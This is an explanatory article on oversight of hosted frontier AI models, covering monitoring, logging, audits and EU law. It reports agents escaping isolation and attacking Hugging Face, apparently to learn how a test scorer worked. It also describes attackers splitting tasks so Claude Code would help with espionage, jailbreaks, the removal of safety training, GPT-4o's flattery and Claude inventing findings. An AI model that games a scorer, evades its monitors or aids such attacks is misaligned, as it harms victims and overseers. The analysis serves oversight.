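# Regulating centrally hosted frontier AI models: oversight and the concentration of control

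## What is a centrally hosted frontier model?

A centrally hosted frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, among the most capable of its time, that runs only on servers belonging to its developer or the developer's cloud partners. Users send requests over the internet and get text, code or images back, without receiving the model itself. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's main GPT models work this way. By contrast, anyone may download, run and modify an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1.

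Governments care about the difference because a hosted model has a known operator, who can monitor how people use it, restrict that use and shut the model down. Some people argue that closed access therefore makes AI easier to regulate. Critics respond that closed access also gives a few firms, and the governments that can command them, control over a general-purpose technology.

### One request, from account to answer

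Suppose a programmer uses an account to ask a hosted model to find a bug in some code. The host is the company that runs the model and can log, limit or stop its use. It decides who may open an account, what proof of identity to ask for and how many requests each account may send. The programmer either types the request into a chat page or sends it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another.

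Before a user's request reaches the model, the host can filter it for signs of forbidden use and block it. The model then computes an answer on the host's chips. Its training may make it refuse certain requests, a safeguard that is part of the model itself, while the filters are separate from it. A second filter can check the answer before the user receives it, and the host can record the whole exchange. The user sees only the request and the response. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as this entire chain, which may contain several language models and other components.

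Users often reach a hosted model through another company's product. In *Structured Access*, the Oxford researcher Toby Shevlane (2022) describes a mathematics chatbot whose maker puts sample exchanges before every question, so that the underlying model follows their pattern and declines other subjects. The maker controls these sample exchanges, but the host can still read them and can notice if the chatbot becomes more open-ended than its maker promised.

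When a cloud company resells a model, it can be harder to tell who hosts it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Claude in two ways. With Claude Platform on AWS, AWS handles login, access control and billing while Anthropic runs the models. With Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the models, and Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* states that Anthropic staff have no access to the machines. AWS also tells Bedrock customers that it does not share their data with Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) reported an exception for Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock, where Anthropic keeps usage data for a time to detect misuse and study the model's behaviour. According to the security firm Securosis, the period is 30 days, and a single account-wide setting turns on sharing for the models concerned. A regulator who wants a hosted model's records may therefore first have to find out which of the two companies holds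 them.

### What the weights are

All of this control depends on who holds the model's weights, the learned numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. Weights are expensive to produce but not to copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights of DeepSeek v3, a strong open model of early 2025, take up about 1.3 terabytes and fit on an ordinary external drive.

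Anyone can download and store open weights, but fewer people can run a large model because the hardware is expensive. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that DeepSeek v3 needs eight Nvidia H200 chips, which cost about $256,000 before the cost of servers. They estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, needs at least eight H100 chips, costing at least $200,000, even in a compressed format. Most individuals and many university groups cannot afford this, but a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group can, and users can rent the chips instead of buying them.

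Shevlane describes software as both information and a tool. Someone with the file and enough computing power has both. Hosting lets a user work with the tool without getting the information needed to rebuild or alter it.

### From internal use to free download

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks the ways developers can release a model on a six-level scale from closed to open, and later work has mostly refined it.

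In the most closed arrangement, a developer uses a model only inside the company, and outsiders may not know it exists. Google at first kept its image generator Imagen internal. The next most restrictive option is vetted access, where the developer picks the users. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company held back from public release over cybersecurity concerns and offered through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing. A public interface opens the model to anyone who accepts the terms, through a chat page, an API, or both. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own examples, without receiving the weights. Resale through a cloud company widens access further.

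The next option is to make the model available for download. Zhang marks this as the point where the developer's operational control ends, which seems right because every earlier option keeps the only copies on machines that the host runs. Later options differ in how much else the developer publishes, such as training code and data, and in what the licence forbids.

Some proposals seek a middle ground between hosting a model and releasing its weights openly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that developers of the most capable models allow only credentialed researchers to download them, an approach modeled on medical data collections such as the UK Biobank. Solaiman had already questioned how well such restrictions work, since a developer cannot fully monitor whether an approved user shares the files. Her example is Stable Diffusion, an image model that Stability AI offered in hosted form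 in 2022 before a planned release of the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days. She still considers such restrictions a useful barrier, and they may be enough for a model of moderate risk.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

The present arrangement grew out of a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that is tiny by current standards, with 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights). OpenAI announced it in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but said it would publish only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI then followed what it called a staged release, publishing a version with 355 million parameters in May and later one with 774 million before the complete model.

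The delay gave researchers some time to study the model but did not keep the capability scarce. *How to Share Dangerous AI* recounts that two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, replicated GPT-2 in August 2019. OpenAI published the full weights nine months after the first announcement. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI also conceded that it could not know of every threat, and it had no way to look for misuse once the weights were public.

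OpenAI changed course with GPT-3 in June 2020 and did not release the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access through an API: the revenue would pay for its research, the models were too large and costly for most customers to run, and it could respond to misuse. Customers had to pass a review before an application went live, and OpenAI promised to cut off uses such as harassment, spam and disguised political campaigning. The first two reasons had little to do with safety. The third may still be valid, but developers who praise hosting on safety grounds also earn money from it.

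Shevlane named the practice structured access and defined it as a controlled interaction that stops users from doing harm with a system and from removing its restrictions. It requires use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, and modification and reproduction controls, which keep users from retraining it, stealing it or building a copy without the restrictions. GPT-2 did not qualify under this definition, because OpenAI had only chosen which files to disclose and when.

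He thought selective disclosure was poorly suited to such software, since a user who knows enough to run a model for good ends can also run it for bad ones. Microsoft researchers had tried a compromise with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was sometimes offensive. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't use the model without that code, but those who found a substitute online could use it without restriction.

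### The argument in two forms

The strong version of the argument for hosting is that regulators can monitor, license or withdraw a model only if it is hosted. A weaker version is that hosting makes these steps easier to take and to reverse.

Much of the case for the strong form comes from what happens after release. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) write that a host can monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. They argue that the host loses all of these abilities over any copy that someone downloads. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, an update made the hosted model GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm. Outside testers noticed, and OpenAI restored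 the previous version. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year.

The table sets out the main levers, drawing on Toh and Jain, Casper and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Lever | Hosted model | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| Log use | The host can record every request and answer | No central record; only indirect signs of use remain |
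| Limit use | The host sets quotas and runs filters | Holders can switch filters off and train refusals away; hardware cost still limits some of them |
| Update | One change reaches all users | The developer can publish a new version, but nobody has to adopt it |
| Ban a user | The host closes the account | Licence terms may forbid a use, but the developer cannot block it |
| Stop the model | The host ends the service | Download sites can remove their files; existing copies keep working |

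The right-hand column describes a copy on the holder's own machines. Many people instead use open-weight models through a hosting company. That company has the same controls over its customers as any other host, but a customer it bans can take the same weights elsewhere.

In a submission to the US telecommunications agency NTIA, OpenAI (2024) said that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI. OpenAI is an interested party describing its own success, and its account does not show how much the hackers lost by being shut out. Still, it is hard to dispute that a developer can cut off users of a model it hosts but not people who run the model on their own hardware.

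Even so, the strong form of the claim is overstated, as licensing shows most clearly. A licence is official permission that a developer must hold before it trains, releases or exports a model. A government can require one before a developer publishes weights, just as it can before a developer opens an API. In its own submission, OpenAI said that developers of very costly models should assess catastrophic risks however they plan to release them. The difference comes after release, because existing copies of published weights still work if the licence is revoked.

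Some monitoring and withdrawal also remain possible with open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) mentions watermarks in a model's output, fingerprints that allow investigators to trace a modified model to its source, and patterns of abuse on similar hosted systems, but concedes that these do not close the gap with hosted models. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier for casual wrongdoers, though a determined one can still find a copy. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, and that protection remains when the weights are copied. Casper and colleagues find the results promising for biological knowledge but uneven elsewhere, and they warn that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that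 stripped the safety training from a Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing.

Hosted models also have weaknesses. Users find jailbreaks, which are ways past the safeguards. Researchers have removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning API, although the provider can detect such attempts and revoke access. Everything in the table's middle column also depends on the provider keeping the weights secure, because a thief could use a stolen model like an open-weight one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known confirmed thefts of model weights as of December 2025, but it warned that data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

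The weak form still holds despite these objections. A host can correct a mistake for all its users at once, and it can also restore a model it should not have withdrawn. How much this matters depends partly on what other models are available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

### Provider control and public oversight

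The host holds every lever in the table. Provider control is the host's own power to watch, restrict and cut off users. Public oversight is the power of a regulator, a court or an independent examiner to inspect the host and bind it. Provider control does not bring public oversight. When a developer uses a model only internally, for example, the company has complete control over it, but the public may not know that there is anything to oversee.

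Supporters of hosting recognized this problem early. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane observed that OpenAI decided for itself which uses of GPT-3 to permit, and suggested giving such decisions to a neutral third party, with government rules to follow eventually. He modeled those rules on alcohol sales, where shops must enforce the state's ban on selling to minors. Toh and Jain go further and want regulators to decide who may use which class of model, arguing that no one independently verifies how developers classify their own systems. Both proposals need a law that binds the host and someone outside the company who can check that it complies, and hosting provides neither.

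Shevlane also argued against publishing weights as a way to spread power. He said that open release lets each user use the model as they like but gives them no say over how others use it, so it does not create collective control. The point is sound, but it leaves the host's power unchanged until somebody passes the law. It also undervalues the freedom to use the model, which matters a good deal to a user who fears losing access.

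Concentrated control raises three worries. One is that a few companies decide what the most capable models may do and for whom, which Solaiman lists first among the considerations in any release. Another is that the state whose law binds the host gains leverage over users abroad. In June 2026, for example, a US order took two Anthropic models offline worldwide. The third is that anyone who builds on a single supplier can lose the model when that supplier stops offering it or changes it. Solaiman and colleagues note that a local copy, by contrast, stays the same version and depends on nobody else.

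## How much can the host see of what users do?

Shevlane expected hosts to monitor how people use their models and to cut off anyone who breaks the rules. He was partly right. Hosts have found scams, propaganda and espionage in their records, but often only after the harm had begun. Large customers have objected to how much data hosts keep.

### From sign-up to ban

Monitoring starts with the account, and Anthropic asks only some users to prove who they are. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that Anthropic may request identification when someone tries to use certain capabilities or as part of routine checks, and that it did not specify which uses trigger a request. The user submits a physical government document and a selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification* rules out photocopies, student cards and digital driving licences. An outside company,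 Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic sets the rules for their use. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed what share of users face the check.

OpenAI also checks organisations that use its API. Under its *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to supply official documents, which OpenAI can compare with registration or tax records, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. An analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) noted that this identifies the organisation but not the individuals who use the model through it. OpenAI is stricter about its most sensitive capabilities. According to its *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, the things that individual applicants to its vetted cybersecurity programme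 should check include identity verification and hardware security keys (physical devices that confirm a login). Identity checks still establish only what they were designed to establish. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had no reliable way to sort users by nationality when a US order required it.

Once a user has access, the host logs the traffic. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for API customers for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. These logs may contain prompts, answers and the results of automated checks.

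The host leaves most of the reading to filters called classifiers, which are smaller AI systems. Classifiers miss some harmful requests and flag some harmless ones, so Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After the June order, it trained another classifier to block the bypass technique that had prompted the order. That classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags ordinary coding and debugging more often. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Other systems search past traffic for patterns of misuse.

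Human investigators follow up the serious cases. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and Threat Intelligence team had found these accounts.

Investigators can learn a great deal from what users type. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports on how much money to extract from each victim. Some asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". These inputs suggested the group was handling hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could see the scammers' messages to the model but not their bank accounts, so it could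 not verify either figure.

The host can then ban the accounts and tell others. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and publicly reported since February 2024. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", which leaves the decision largely to Anthropic. After the June order, it also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to send the government its threat reports before publishing them. The law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so the company keeps flagged images for staff to review even when a customer's contract otherwise forbids retention (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026).

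### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-documented test of this system began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic detected an espionage operation that was using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. An agent is a model that can carry out tasks with software tools as well as answer questions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

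The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude searched networks for weaknesses, broke in, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. Anthropic estimated from the speed and volume of requests that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings before letting it proceed.

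Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person could type them. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude extensively to go through the data.

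By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. There was also evidence that it had passed lasting access to other teams. Closing a Claude account does not remove that access. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how long it ran before anyone noticed.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that independent analysts found the tools unsophisticated and largely open source. The way the group coordinated them and the volume of work were new. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results. Most of what the public knows about the case comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that its model is powerful and that its monitoring works.

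The case partly supports the argument for hosting. Anthropic could reconstruct the operation stage by stage and shut the group out. But the group was detected because of the scale and persistence of its activity, and a slower campaign against fewer targets might have lasted longer.

Similar methods have since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The actors ranged from state services to lone individuals. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations. Anthropic could describe the group's tools, its targets and even one operator's online alias, but the group had already stolen over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

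Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in this period. This is weak evidence that the models' stronger safeguards work, because Fable 5 had been generally available for only about two months of the period and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

### Searching for one conversation in a million

When misuse is rare, even a very accurate classifier can flag far more innocent conversations than malicious ones. Suppose a host handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent ones. Each day it produces 95 true flags and about 100,000 false ones. Fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct, because innocent conversations outnumber malicious ones by about a million to one.

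The host then adds a second check, which keeps 90 per cent of the true flags and 1 per cent of the false ones.

| Stage of the illustration | Malicious conversations | Innocent conversations | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic in a day | 100 | about 100 million | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | about 100,000 | about 0.1% |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 86 | about 1,000 | about 8% |

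The second check makes human review practical. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per flag, reviewing everything the classifier flags would take about 16,700 hours a day, or about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts. After the second check, 23 people could do it, but about 14 of the 100 malicious conversations now go undetected.

About 12 of every 13 conversations that reach a reviewer are innocent, so reviewers would read about 1,000 innocent conversations a day. If the host skipped human review and banned everyone still under suspicion, it would ban the users in those conversations too. These errors would probably most often affect people whose normal work resembles misuse, such as security engineers looking for flaws in their own company's software.

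The second check helps this much only if it uses new evidence. If it relies on the same signs in the same text, it will tend to make the same mistakes as the classifier. The user's other activity is one source of new evidence. An attacker who needs many conversations gives the host many chances to notice. If each conversation had an independent 14.5 per cent chance of escaping both checks, three in a row would all escape only about 0.3 per cent of the time. Real conversations are not independent, since a disguise that works once may well work again. Still, a host that can connect several conversations, which requires somebody to store them, has more to judge by than one that sees each in isolation.

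### Thirty days of logs

Many businesses had zero data retention contracts, under which the host keeps neither the prompt nor the answer after processing a request. Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. The rule changed nothing for individual subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* observed that it overrode zero-retention agreements that businesses had already negotiated.

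Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A security engineer might have good reason to ask either question, so a classifier that checks them separately has little evidence of misuse. GTG-1002's divided tasks posed the same problem.

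Under the rule's protections, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. For customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud platform, the logs stay with the cloud company. These measures limit casual snooping, but a customer whose contract kept its material unrecorded must still accept a stored copy.

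An Anthropic risk report, quoted by Channel Insider, predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Customers had practical reasons to object, as well as a general dislike of surveillance. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* recounts that many regulated firms must control who sees privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. They also have to notify their own customers and update contracts when they add another company that holds their data.

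On 19 August, OpenAI offered an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. Automated checks look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's with encryption keys that only the customer holds. When the checks find a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity but does not see the conversation.

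Two weeks later Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. Businesses can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems analyse them and send any flags to the customer's staff. As The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* points out, Anthropic still requires monitoring but lets customers control where and how they store the data.

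These systems suggest that a host can look for patterns without holding everyone's conversations. They also change who judges the flags. Anthropic's design sends the warning to the customer, which works much better when the customer is a victim of stolen credentials and wants to know than when the customer is the wrongdoer. OpenAI keeps a signal that it can act on, but without the conversation it has little evidence of whether a flag is correct. A customer who appeals can choose to share the relevant content, but this gives up some of the privacy that the system protects.

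The change is not complete. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30-day retention as the default for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Eligible businesses can temporarily use these models with zero retention until the new system reaches them. Real-time classifiers still check their traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement. But for now Anthropic is giving up these customers' stored records, which it had called necessary for effective detection. Neither its announcement nor OpenAI's gives a figure for how much misuse longer records catch that single-request checks would miss, so it is hard to say how much the arrangement reduces safety.

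The outcome also reflects who could bargain. Anthropic's consultations included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Individual subscribers got no comparable change. Zero retention is also conditional for the businesses that have it. OpenAI can withdraw it from a particular customer, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that classifiers have flagged.

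### Where the host's view ends

Keeping logs for longer does not help a host identify someone who is using an account under another person's name. In one case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, criminals stole API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the host. They used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from the legitimate customer, who may have passed every identity check. Forged or borrowed documents create a similar problem at sign-up.

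When people use a model through a reseller or an app, the host sees the intermediary's account and may not know who typed a given request. If the host finds misuse, it can ask the intermediary to identify the user, or it can cut off the whole product, including users who did nothing wrong. OpenAI makes customers with zero retention responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its rules. That moves part of the monitoring to companies that may have less expertise or less reason to look for misuse.

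Each host also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it was increasingly finding malicious actors who appeared to use several companies' models. Anthropic acknowledges that in the GTG-1002 case it could see only the use of Claude. A request that looks harmless to one company might look suspicious next to the same person's requests to another. But to combine those records, companies would have to share more information about their users, including some who turn out to be innocent.

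Another OpenAI case shows that a refusal may achieve little. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert influence operation against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports on the wider programme, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports also suggested that the programme employed at least hundreds of people and ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own machines. OpenAI banned the account.

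### What remains visible with open weights

OpenAI learned about those locally run models only because the user described them to a hosted one. Open-weight use normally leaves only indirect signs.

Download counts give a rough idea of interest in a model whose weights are public. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, but one copy may serve thousands of people or sit unused. Researchers can also examine the modified versions that people publish. They have found thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and some built specifically for malicious tasks, but they can't find versions that people keep private. A developer can learn more by hosting a model before publishing its weights, and can change its plans if it sees unexpected uses.

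Harm can also provide evidence. Casper and colleagues cite findings that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The target of a cyberattack may notice the intrusion. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that attacks by then-current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. A defender can block such an attack whichever model is behind it.

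## Can outsiders check the host?

Most of what the public knows about the misuse of hosted models comes from the hosts. Anthropic and OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and they worked from logs that nobody else could read. Hosting lets a company see closely how people use its models, but it doesn't help outsiders check the company. To learn more, researchers need the host's permission, and regulators need a law that gives them access.

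### What each kind of access can show

The easiest way to examine a hosted model is to question it, which researchers call black-box testing. Stephen Casper and others argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a serious audit needs more. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the London defence institute RUSI, summarises their argument: testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their own assumptions influence which ones they try. They may also misidentify the cause of an odd answer because they don't know how the developer built the model.

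If a model answered 0.3 per cent of dangerous requests, it would still refuse all 1,000 in a test about one time in twenty. Testers who see 1,000 refusals therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 0.3 per cent with the usual 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a million dangerous requests would produce about 3,000 harmful answers. Real attackers would probably succeed more often, because they keep rewording a request until something works.

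Outside testing can disprove a host's safety claim more easily than it can confirm it, because a single harmful answer proves that the model can give it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* calls this an existence proof and considers closed models good enough for it.

The same paper finds closed models much less suitable for other research, partly because the host may change a model without notice. Performance on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Researchers can no longer repeat the GPT-3.5 comparison, because neither version is still available. A hosted product also combines the model with hidden instructions and filters, so a tester can't tell whether a refusal came from the model, the instructions or the filters. This matters for safety because the developer's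 own staff may use the model without the filters. The tester also usually sees only the text of an answer, without the probabilities the model gave to the alternatives, which would help show how confident it was.

Hurel and colleagues describe three levels of access. At the lowest, the examiner sees the model's outputs and basic documents. The middle level adds some internal information, such as word probabilities, and lets the examiner fine-tune the model. At the highest, the examiner also gets the weights, the internal states, the training data and the developer's design documents. All of this access concerns the model, so an examiner who wants to check the company also has to question staff and read logs.

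| Access | What an examiner can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | That the model can do a harmful thing, or that a safeguard fails on a particular request | Whether it would fail on requests nobody tried; whether the model or a filter refused |
| Internal states and weights | How the model behaves without filters; how easily fine-tuning removes its refusals; some of what happens inside it before an answer | Why the developer trained it this way; how the company uses it |
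| Training records | Which data and rewards may explain a behaviour; whether test questions were in the training data | What the finished model does in practice |
| Staff and logs | Who used the model, when alarms went off and how the company responded | Anything the company did not record or did not hand over |

More access also creates more ways to lose control of the model. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that stays open after a test has ended. These risks are a legitimate concern, but they also give developers a convenient reason to keep examiners out. Google supported the study and people from frontier developers took part in its workshops, which may explain why it pays so much attention to the developer's security. The study covers private evaluators but not government regulators, who may be able to insist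 on access.

### What the EU can demand

Some European and foreign developers have already promised outsiders access by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. They agree to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including, where appropriate, access to the model's internal components and to versions without safeguards. Hurel and colleagues point out that there is no agreed definition of "sufficient".

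The AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers, which it exercises through its AI Office. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documents that developers of general-purpose models must keep under the Act, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. The AI Office may first talk informally with the developer. A formal request must include its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. A panel of independent scientists that advises the office can also ask the Commission to send a request.

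Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model if it cannot tell from the documents whether the developer complies, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, for example after a warning from the scientific panel. The Office can appoint independent experts, and the Commission can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An evaluation may also lead to an order to restrict or recall the model.

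These powers supply much of the outside scrutiny that hosting lacks on its own, because a public body chooses the examiner and the host cannot lawfully refuse. But neither article mentions a right to inspect offices or question staff, and a developer might dispute whether "other technical means" include handing over the weights. The Commission could only use the powers from 2 August 2026, so they have a short history. It must also protect any trade secrets it learns, so outsiders may hear little about an evaluation.

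A larger gap is that the Act's duties apply only to models that a developer places on the EU market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. The duties probably don't cover a model that a company uses only in-house, though lawyers could argue about whether they cover one that the company needs to provide a product it sells in Europe.

### Models that only the company can use

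Internal deployment, where a developer uses a model inside the company, is the main gap in outside oversight. Outsiders can at least test the outputs of a public model, as they did when GPT-4o began to flatter its users, but they can't test an internal one.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed how much can stay hidden from outsiders. To test how well its models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that distributes many open-weight models. The agents seem to have been looking for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

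About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a model the public had never used. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, but OpenAI had turned off its cybersecurity filters for the test.

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, discovered it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had entered part of its network and obtained some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face had told the police but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, writes that the company took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and realised this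 only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents moving through OpenAI's network. On-call staff investigated and decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face came about two weeks later, so stopping the earlier activity might not have prevented it. Still, OpenAI missed what its agents were doing even though it owned the machines, had the records and could have shut the test down at any time.

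Hugging Face could raise the alarm because the agents had broken into its systems. They also compromised OpenAI's infrastructure. If they had attacked only OpenAI, the public would probably have had to rely on OpenAI to report it, because no other company would have had evidence of an intrusion. Outsiders had to wait for the details even after the disclosure. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were asking OpenAI for more information. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. The report appeared on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began.

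CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has since changed its procedures and will apply its safety benchmarks to models it does not release, alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem, and automatically pause work if nobody resolves it. These changes are sensible, but only OpenAI can see whether it carries them out.

CyberScoop also reports OpenAI's finding that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the consumer version of ChatGPT. An examiner who tested only the consumer version could therefore reach a reassuring conclusion that would not hold for models used inside the company.

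The EU's new powers did not yet apply in July, and they might not cover a similar case today. The AI Office could ask about GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had placed it on the European market, but the prototype that caused most of the damage looks like the kind of research model that the Act exempts.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The closest thing to an outside inspection was a six-day visit to OpenAI by three researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They had far more access than an ordinary customer, and more than most proposals for model testing would provide.

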